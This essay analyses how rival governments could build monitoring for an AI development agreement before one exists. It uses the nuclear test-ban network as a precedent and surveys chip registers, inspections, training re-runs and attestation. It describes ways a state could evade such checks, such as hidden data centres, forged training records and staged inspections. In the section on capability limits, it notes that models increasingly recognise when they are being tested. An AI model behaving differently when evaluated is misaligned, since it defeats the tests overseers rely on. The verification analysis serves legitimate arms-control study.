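Procedures for incidents and testing avoid most of these problems, and both governments have said they want to discuss AI's risks. A first session could produce a list of contacts, a short list of past cross-border incidents, and a date for a test message. None of that would set either country back in the race. An agreement to slow AI development would require both to give up some progress, and each government would want to check what the other was doing in its data centres.

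## Why build monitoring before there is an agreement?

If the United States and China decided tomorrow to limit frontier training, they would have no agreed way to check each other's data centres. Bostrom closes his 2019 paper with reasons to start developing one before signing an agreement rather than after. The nuclear test ban is a good case for evaluating those reasons, because an international group began designing its monitoring network 20 years before there was a treaty.

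### The timing argument

Bostrom doubts that the world would act fast enough if it waited for a particular danger to appear before building strong surveillance and strong global institutions. He acknowledges that both are dangerous, so even someone who worries about technologies that could destroy civilization might prefer to wait. His example is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could destroy them. Scrapping most nuclear weapons would have cut that risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

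Perhaps the danger was not great enough to force a settlement. Bostrom replies that a more dangerous technology might also be harder to govern, if it gave states stronger reasons to use it or to break their promises. He admits in a footnote that the record is mixed. Governments have done badly on global warming but have dealt successfully with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Even willing governments need time to reach an agreement. Someone has to explain why it is necessary and answer objections, and then governments have to negotiate the terms and details and set up bodies to carry them out. One country can hold out for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. Yet there may be little time between when everyone sees the danger and when protection must be working. Bostrom says this interval could even be negative, meaning that protection would have to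 be working before everyone sees the danger. People may deny the danger until it is too late, or those who understand it may be unable to explain it without teaching others how to cause the harm.

Some invented figures illustrate how much building early could help. Suppose that negotiating an agreement takes one year, building the monitoring takes two, and the interval is equally likely to be anything from zero to four years. Governments that negotiate first and then build need three years, so they have a 25 per cent chance of being in time. If they do both at once, they need two years and the chance is 50 per cent. If the monitoring already exists, they need only one year and the chance is 75 per cent. In the other 25 per cent of cases, having the monitoring ready would not be enough, because they would have needed the agreement itself before the danger was plain.

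### Watching people and watching states

Bostrom proposes a standby system for monitoring individuals. He imagines that a biology laboratory publishes a result and a blogger then explains how anyone could use it for mass killing. The authorities might have hours or days to start watching everybody, but a system that could do this would take many years to build. So he suggests that a state could develop the ability to watch people and intervene in real time, and at first use it at far less than full capacity. In his deliberately Orwellian illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI software passes suspicious scenes to human officers. This would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of global output to cover the whole world.

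For dangers that arise between states, such as an arms race, he proposes global governance rather than this. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could either reduce those dangers or increase them. It might make arms treaties easier to verify. But he finds it equally plausible that more control at home would make conflict between states worse, unless they had a reliable way of settling disputes. The bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations very effectively.

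A government that knows what every large data centre on its territory is doing can give a rival accurate declarations and stop an AI company from breaking a promise the government wants to keep. The same government could also order its companies into a secret project and silence any employee who objected.

The timing argument applies to states. Bostrom compares the world to a squirrel storing nuts and advises using times of relative peace to build better mechanisms for resolving international disputes. Applying the standby idea to AI monitoring between rivals extends it to a case that differs from the original in important ways.

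| | Watching individuals | Monitoring AI development between states |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A state can impose it on its own people | Each government has to let the other check |
| What to watch | Everyone, all the time | Mainly large data centres and their chips |
| Tolerable misses | Almost none, if one person can destroy a city | Some, if others still have time to respond |
| After an alarm | Police intervene | Governments decide whether to believe it and what to do |

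Long building times are a problem in both cases. Both also allow for standby capacity, meaning monitoring or enforcement systems that people build and test in advance but do not yet fully use. AI monitoring doesn't need near-total coverage, so it is far less intrusive than freedom tags. It is closer to the modest first steps Bostrom recommends for biotechnology, such as tracking key equipment, checking who buys it and improving systems for whistleblowers.

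Bostrom's point about the power to act doesn't carry over either. He says that a world with effective policing on standby would already have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition. Idle instruments in two rival countries would still leave the world without any institution that can make states cooperate, which is another part of that condition. If AI ever became a weapon that a lone person could use to kill millions, the argument for watching individuals would again apply in full.

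### The network that nobody built

In September 1957 the United States carried out the first nuclear explosion that was completely contained underground. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT. Outsiders can detect such a test only by the waves it sends through the ground, which they have to tell apart from those of earthquakes. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how this problem helped to defeat the first attempt at a complete test ban.

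Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The two sides left open who would decide on these inspections. The West wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

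Nobody built the monitoring network proposed in 1958. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their leaders apparently favoured a complete ban, but they left out underground tests, partly because of a general belief that seismologists could not monitor them well enough. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the 1958 network would have exceeded that standard about tenfold.

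This is strong evidence that a lack of monitoring can keep governments from reaching an agreement they want. It is weaker evidence that having the monitoring would have been enough to get one. Scientists can estimate the smallest explosion a network will detect, but Richards and Zavales stress that whether this is good enough is a political question. A government that doesn't want a treaty can always ask for a better network. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, complained that an earlier American panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

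### Twenty years of rehearsal

After another expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. As the seismologist Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story*, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up an ad hoc Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to specify a worldwide system of stations, communication links and data centres. The group, which included American and Soviet scientists, worked under a series of mandates until August 1996. It did not have to settle whether there should be a treaty.

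At first, analysts in each country measured the times and sizes of signals on their own recordings and sent them to the others by telex. The group's first global trial, in 1984, exchanged mainly these short summaries. The second, in 1991, added full recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The third ran from January 1995 to February 2000 with a single prototype centre in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre collected data from over 200 facilities. The trials worked mainly with natural earthquakes, so the scientists could rehearse almost all of the work without a treaty or a violation.

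The third trial began full-scale operation while diplomats were still negotiating the ban. They had started in January 1994 and never reached consensus in Geneva, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text instead on 10 September 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). The negotiations took less than three years and followed more than 17 years of technical work. The prototype centre later handed its software to a permanent centre in Vienna.

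The experts did not bring about the treaty. Their designs were of little use while the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing, and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. But once governments wanted a ban, negotiators had a tested system instead of the rival guesses of 1958.

An AI agreement could not wait 20 years, but much of that time was spent waiting for governments to change their minds and for communications to improve. The third trial began only 14 months after a planning workshop in Sicily, because the people, the procedures and many of the stations already existed.

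### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, and 188 states have signed it, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States and China, still have not. Since 1997 a provisional secretariat in Vienna has nevertheless been building and running the monitoring network for the future treaty organisation, the CTBTO. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these totals for the end of 2025:

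| Type of station | What it picks up | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |
| Total | | 293 | 321 |

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017 (CTBTO, 2022). It can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026) and a tenth of the five kilotons that the 1958 plan aimed for. During the Cold War, the United States also paid for NORSAR, a large group of seismic instruments in Norway. Researchers later compared its recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that it had missed no tests, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

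The stations are already in use. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but nobody can demand one until it is in force, so they are strictly standby capacity. The CTBTO rehearses them anyway. It held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025), and a third in Namibia this autumn. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in November that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in the Namibia exercise.

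The longer an agreement takes, the more it costs to keep a monitoring system ready. More than 130 stations in the CTBTO's network needed maintenance or technical help in 2025. The CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life, yet its member states have frozen its budget for 2026 and 2027. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that money problems were threatening the monitoring. AI chips change much faster than seismometers, so instruments designed for AI data centres could be out of date within a few years of installation.

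The test ban was also easier to monitor. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, so many of the monitoring stations can be outside the country being monitored. A training run gives off no such signal, so monitors would probably need some access to the data centre or its records, which makes consent harder to get and early trials more important.

### Silence and suspicion

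People may put too much trust in a monitoring system that reports no violations. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. If the system has an 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating within a year, a year without an alarm should lower that suspicion to about 2 per cent. If the rival has found a way to cut the chance of detection to 20 per cent, the suspicion should fall only to about 8 per cent. Officials who don't know which is the case may become less suspicious than they should be.

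A current dispute shows the difficulty. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior US official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. In rock this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a test of 300 tonnes would look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

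The network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and CTBTO (2026) stated that the data could not show their cause. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An inspection might have settled the matter, but nobody could order one without a treaty in force. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

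The CTBTO handled the risk of false reassurance well by publishing what its network can detect and admitting that this case fell below the limit. American officials had voiced concerns about Chinese testing since 2019, so the stations didn't create the suspicion. Their data at least showed that any explosion had been small or well muffled. A country also gains less from cheating on a small scale. Liang reports that tests of under 100 tonnes are useful for safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, but that improving more advanced designs takes larger tests.

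The same reassurance may not apply to AI. If a small hidden project could reach superintelligence, the most important violations might go undetected. Two governments with sensors but no right to follow up could also end up arguing over an ambiguous reading with no way to resolve it. Preparations for AI monitoring should therefore cover on-site inspections as well as instruments.

### Building for the wrong danger

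A monitoring system built before an agreement may track the wrong thing. If governments had prepared to monitor every training run above 10²⁶ operations, they would have caught Grok 3 and missed DeepSeek's R1, although the two models scored almost the same. If developers find methods that need even less compute, a system built around giant data centres could end up monitoring sites that developers no longer need.

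The test-ban experts faced a milder version of this problem. They worked on seismic signals for nearly two decades, and the treaty then called for three other kinds of station as well. Their work was still useful. The prototype centre began with seismic data alone and later added the other types, using the same staff and much of the same system for collecting and sharing data. The data flow has grown from about 3 megabytes a day in the 1991 trial to 36 gigabytes now. Their experience suggests starting with whatever would serve many possible agreements, such as trained inspectors, secure links and agreed formats for records, and leaving the exact limits until later.

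Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find out which are dangerous, a step that would come before building monitoring. A complete map is hardly feasible, because the most surprising inventions are the hardest to map. But governments could still use a partial map of the routes to superintelligence to judge whether counting chips would detect most of them.

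### Who holds the key?

Bostrom calls the worst outcome "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a bad government only has to switch on an existing system for watching everyone. He suggests designing the system so that it operates only if several independent parties agree, and so that each official sees only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

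The point about panic is plausible, but it could be used to justify almost any surveillance whose builders thought themselves careful. Bostrom concedes that others could subvert a well-meant project, that its faults might appear only after some normal use, and that others elsewhere could copy it without the safeguards. Ćirković adds that surveillance may help produce the people it is meant to stop, because repression radicalises some of its victims. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so he shows that the effect is conceivable but not how common it is.

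The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more hopeful about design. He asks whether people could build "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it protects ordinary liberties while stopping catastrophes. Past surveillance systems mostly served a regime, had little outside oversight and rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He finds this encouraging because designers have barely tried the obvious improvements, though he offers no finished design.

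Monitoring data centres would threaten citizens much less than freedom tags, but it would create risks for states and companies. Details of a rival's computing sites could help a thief, and would also serve as a target list for the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. The test-ban network limits abuse by spreading control. Its facilities are in 89 countries and member states receive the data in near-real time, so no single government can easily hide or invent a reading. A monitoring system for AI could share control in the same way, but it could not share its data as openly, because the data might reveal commercial and military secrets.

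A monitoring system can also be put to new uses. The CTBTO's data now help with tsunami warnings and research on whales and monsoons, and Global Issues' *CTBTO to Install Two Nuclear Monitoring Stations in Ecuador* (2016) quotes a description of this as "a wider mission than its creators ever foresaw". These uses are harmless and may help keep governments paying. The likely extra uses of AI monitoring are less benign. Records of which chips are where would help Washington enforce its export controls, and Beijing would know this before it agreed to anything. A rule that every party must approve each new use would help, but collecting less would be safer because there would be fewer records to misuse.

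### Do the doubts about Bostrom's hypothesis matter here?

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the wider argument. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme but unlikely scenarios can support either more governance or less, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. He complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance without looking equally hard for new drawbacks. Bostrom says he leaves the drawbacks almost entirely aside because they are already well known.

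Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but notes that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such catastrophic inventions are extremely unlikely even without stronger policing or global government. He thinks Bostrom's remedy is extreme and worth considering only if the first hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is close. He suspects that there are other solutions.

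These are good reasons not to let a thought experiment justify a surveillance state, but they are weaker objections to monitoring between governments. The data Hanson says are missing concern individuals and small groups, and states can clearly do enormous damage. His warning about extreme cases still applies, because fear of superintelligence could be used to justify almost any intrusion.

Preparing AI monitoring can also be justified without the hypothesis, as long as there is a reasonable chance that rivals will one day want an agreement in a hurry. In the earlier example, having the monitoring ready raised the chance of reaching one in time from 25 to 75 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that both governments will come to want a deal, building early raises the overall chance of a timely agreement by 5 percentage points. The monitoring is then worth building if a timely agreement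 would be worth more than 20 times what the monitoring costs. For a $1 billion system, the agreement would have to be worth more than $20 billion, which is less than half of what Alibaba alone plans to spend on AI over three years.

This calculation leaves out two ways preparation could do harm. A rival might mistake one country's monitoring project for espionage, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s when it objected to inspections without a prior commitment to a ban. Governments might also use technical talks as a substitute for restraint, and nuclear tests continued throughout the expert group's first 16 years. Joint work reduces the risk of suspicion because each side knows what the instruments can detect. A fixed date for a full trial would make it easier to spot when talks are replacing restraint.

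## What could be monitored without exposing a country's secrets?

A government that agreed to limit frontier training would have to let its rival check data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. The checks would have to reveal whether that government was cheating and very little else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into parts. Each country first declares its large groups of AI chips and what they are doing. The other side then has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the country has no undeclared chips. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so closely monitoring known data centres achieves little if the country can run thousands of chips somewhere else.

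### Counting and locating chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could count new chips at the factory. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an international directory that would track each chip from the factory to its owner and record every resale. If a chip disappeared on the way, its last holder would have to account for it.

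Such a directory would start with a large gap. Epoch AI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that public sources link nearly 16 million of these to a company, but that the buildings Epoch AI has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

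A register lists where each chip should be, and a timing test can check whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires its secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several servers can narrow down the area.

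Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this test as highly effective and not invasive, and think it could be working in about a year. But it cannot find an unplugged chip, and anyone who extracts a chip's key could answer for that chip while it is somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest ordering owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner who has secretly sold them cannot do.

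### Looking from outside

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment is the main sign. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to search. A state could also hide a data centre underground or under water, or divide the work among several small sites.

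Satellites can already be used without anyone's permission, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement because a careful state can evade them. Evasion is risky, though, because it can let more outsiders into the secret. For example, a government that wanted to hide a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one.

Power meters inside a data centre can reveal more. If the declared work should keep the chips busy 70 per cent of the time and the meters suggest 95 per cent, the owner would have to explain the difference. With a 5 per cent margin of error, though, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide secret work on 5,000 of them. Nobody yet has a dependable way to calculate how much power a given piece of AI work should take, and somebody would have to make and install the sensors.

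### Inspecting the building

Inspectors can take a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers against the register, and switch the machines on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits.

People can also stage an inspection. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly involved filling a site with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Video inspections are cheaper, but the owner could use AI to fake the footage.

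Even a genuine chip in the right place may be used to break the rules. An inspector standing next to it cannot tell whether someone is using it to train a frontier model or to forecast the weather.

### Re-running part of the training

Shavit's paper is the origin of most later proposals for checking what a chip has done. His method has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the AI model that is in its memory and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to get from any other data.
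2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask for the record that explains each one.
4. They choose a few stretches of the record at random and repeat the training from one saved version to the next. The result should roughly match the developer's. It won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small variations.

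Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, but repeating a sample can be enough. Suppose a record has 1,000 stretches and the developer has faked 50 of them. Repeating 45 stretches chosen at random gives a 90 per cent chance of including at least one fake, and uses 4.5 per cent of the original compute.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take. In a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within a month. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 230 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

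The weak point is forgery. A government might use more compute to forge an innocent-looking record than it used for the forbidden run, and researchers have already passed early versions of the re-running test with forged records. One defence is to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. Shavit presented the method as a list of problems to solve, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed forgery as unsolved.

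### Chips that report on themselves

Many AI chips already have security features that could help with monitoring. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model. It could also block unlicensed work. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially.

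This is the only approach that directly measures what a chip is computing, but its security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in comparable technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD. Owners often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

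Separate devices fitted next to the chips could instead record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. Engineers could design these devices purely for security and add them to chips already in use. But the most revealing devices would have to tap connections built into the chip package, so manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around both kinds of technology until they have had far more development and hostile testing.

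### Asking people

A secret project needs staff, and any of them may reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one would report it. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a state can frighten everyone at once. Tens of thousands of people worked on Soviet biological weapons, yet the programme's scale stayed secret for about 15 years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers for information and offering them and their families asylum. It cites as a model for payment the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

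Inspectors could also interview employees, as the treaty banning chemical weapons already allows at chemical plants. People who have agreed on a lie may contradict each other, but a small, well-rehearsed group may not. A better lie detector would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend building one because governments could easily abuse it.

Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find a covert project. Both will become less useful as AI takes over research, because fewer people will need to know about a project. People will still have to build and maintain the data centres, but some of them, such as electricians, may not know what the chips are for.

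### How many chips would a cheat have to hide?

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then need roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days.

That number falls as developers find more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The table shows what this would mean for a cheat. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, and the costs assume $30,000 a chip. The last column shows how many chips inspectors would have to check at random, in a country with a million registered chips, for a 90 per cent chance of finding one used to cheat.

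| When the run takes place | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) | Cost of chips ($ million) | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 32 | 960 | 71 |
| One year later | 5,400 | 5 | 160 | 430 |
| Two years later | 900 | 0.9 | 27 | 2,600 |

Satellites would probably notice the first of these sites but could easily miss the other two. Random checks remain practical in every row, but only if the cheat uses registered chips. If a government kept 900 chips off the register, it would be hiding about one in every 22,000 of the world's chips.

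A cheat could hide the run even now by spreading it over a year instead of 90 days. It would then need only about 8,000 chips, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect.

The sixfold gain is an estimate of past progress and may not continue, especially under an agreement that restricted research. A secret project would also miss discoveries that other laboratories no longer published. But recent evidence suggests that compute is an even poorer guide to capability than outsiders had assumed. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three generations of powerful internal models"), he added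 that many took far fewer. xAI's Grok 3, a much weaker model from early 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶.

A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have exceeded that threshold.

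### What should a limit measure?

Compute is the easiest thing to check, because chips are physical objects that use power. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to keep holding back the same capability. Each cut would add more sites and owners to monitor.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty with low thresholds. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips in one place outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the chip limit would help enforce the ban. But they would need only 18 days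 to reach 10²², so the limit would do little to enforce the approval rule.

A limit on capability would address people's fears more directly. Inspectors could test a model and stop its release or further training if it passed some level of skill at building weapons or doing AI research. The main problem is that inspectors can only test models they know about. It is also easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

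A more technical measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

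Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but saw several drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that now teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could greatly improve a model's skills without changing its loss. Two governments would also have to agree on the text used to measure loss and keep it secret so nobody could train on it.

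A limit on research would address the cause of the efficiency gains, but it would be the hardest to verify. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Inspectors would have to read companies' code, station auditors in their offices and monitor researchers' computers, all of which would expose valuable secrets.

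Scher's more modest proposal is for reviewers to check the code for undeclared methods whenever a developer trains a model on a large, monitored site. A secret laboratory might still invent a new method, but it could not use that method on the biggest machines without revealing it. The review might expose few secrets, because an AI reviewer could report only whether the code broke the rules.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its compute. Governments could use figures like these as a warning that AI was beginning to improve itself quickly, even if no single training run was unusually large.

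Compute is probably most useful for deciding which sites to inspect. Governments could then use capability tests to decide what those sites may do next. They could lower the compute threshold for inspection as methods improved, without treating it as a measure of danger. They would still have no good way to deal with a very small secret laboratory, unless its discoveries needed a large site to become dangerous.

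### When monitoring helps an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security (summarised in Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). For example, inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also learn which sites their own government could attack.

Suppose an agreement is worth 8 to a country. Cheating would gain it 10 if undetected and lose it 20 if caught, so inspections deter cheating only if they catch it at least a third of the time. Suppose also that inspections this thorough give the rival a 5 per cent chance of crippling the country's AI industry, a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, less than the agreement is worth, so the country should accept. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10 and the country should refuse, even though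 both sides want the agreement's limit and inspections would deter cheating.

The fear has some basis in experience. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

The verification methods differ a great deal in how much they expose:

| Method | How ready it is | What the host has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
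| Chip register | Possible for new chips; many old ones are missing | Who owns how many chips |
| Timing test for location | About a year away | Roughly where each chip is |
| Satellite images | In use | Nothing that it could easily withhold |
| Site inspection | Usable now | The building's layout, equipment and security |
| Re-running part of the training | Still research | The model and its data, unless both sides share a secure computer |
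| Reports from the chip itself | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Code and data, unless the chip keeps them encrypted |
| Sensors and data taps | Mostly not built | Power use and samples of data traffic |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Whatever the employee knows |

Baker and colleagues think a list of data centres is less sensitive than the models inside them, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because each superpower also had missiles in submarines at secret positions and so could survive the loss of its listed bases. A country that had declared all its large data centres would have no hidden reserve.

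American companies already face a milder version of this trade-off. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR studied internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and describe what was missing. Readers can't check the removed evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement, and the American and Chinese governments have no evaluator that both would trust that much.

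### The red light and the green light

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with warheads. The radiation from a sealed container can show whether it holds weapons-grade plutonium, but a detailed reading may also reveal the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector and computer inside a shielded box analyse the radiation and show only a green light for yes or a red light for no. American scientists demonstrated a working system at Los Alamos in 2000, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

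The host needs to know that the box doesn't leak the reading, and the inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged it to show a green light whatever it measures. One way to assure both sides is to keep the electronics very simple and build several identical boxes. Each side can then pick some at random to take apart before they use one of the others.

A cleverer version avoids recording the secret. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak described a way to compare a warhead with one the inspector already accepts as genuine. Suppose a real warhead would add 700 marks to one detector and 400 to another. The host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with 300 and 600 marks, so that a real warhead brings both to 1,000. A fake would give uneven totals. The inspector decides at random which set of loaded detectors to use on which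 warhead, so the host cannot prepare a set to suit the fake. If everything is genuine, the inspector sees only identical totals.

In demonstrations, information barriers eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but no arms treaty in force has yet relied on one to confirm that a warhead is real. The demonstrations show that rivals can design such equipment together, but not that governments will accept it.

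The AI equivalent is what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connection. The inspecting country could supply and guard the machines while the host controlled everything that left the room. The host would load its model and training record onto the machines, which would repeat part of the training or run a safety test and output only a pass or fail.

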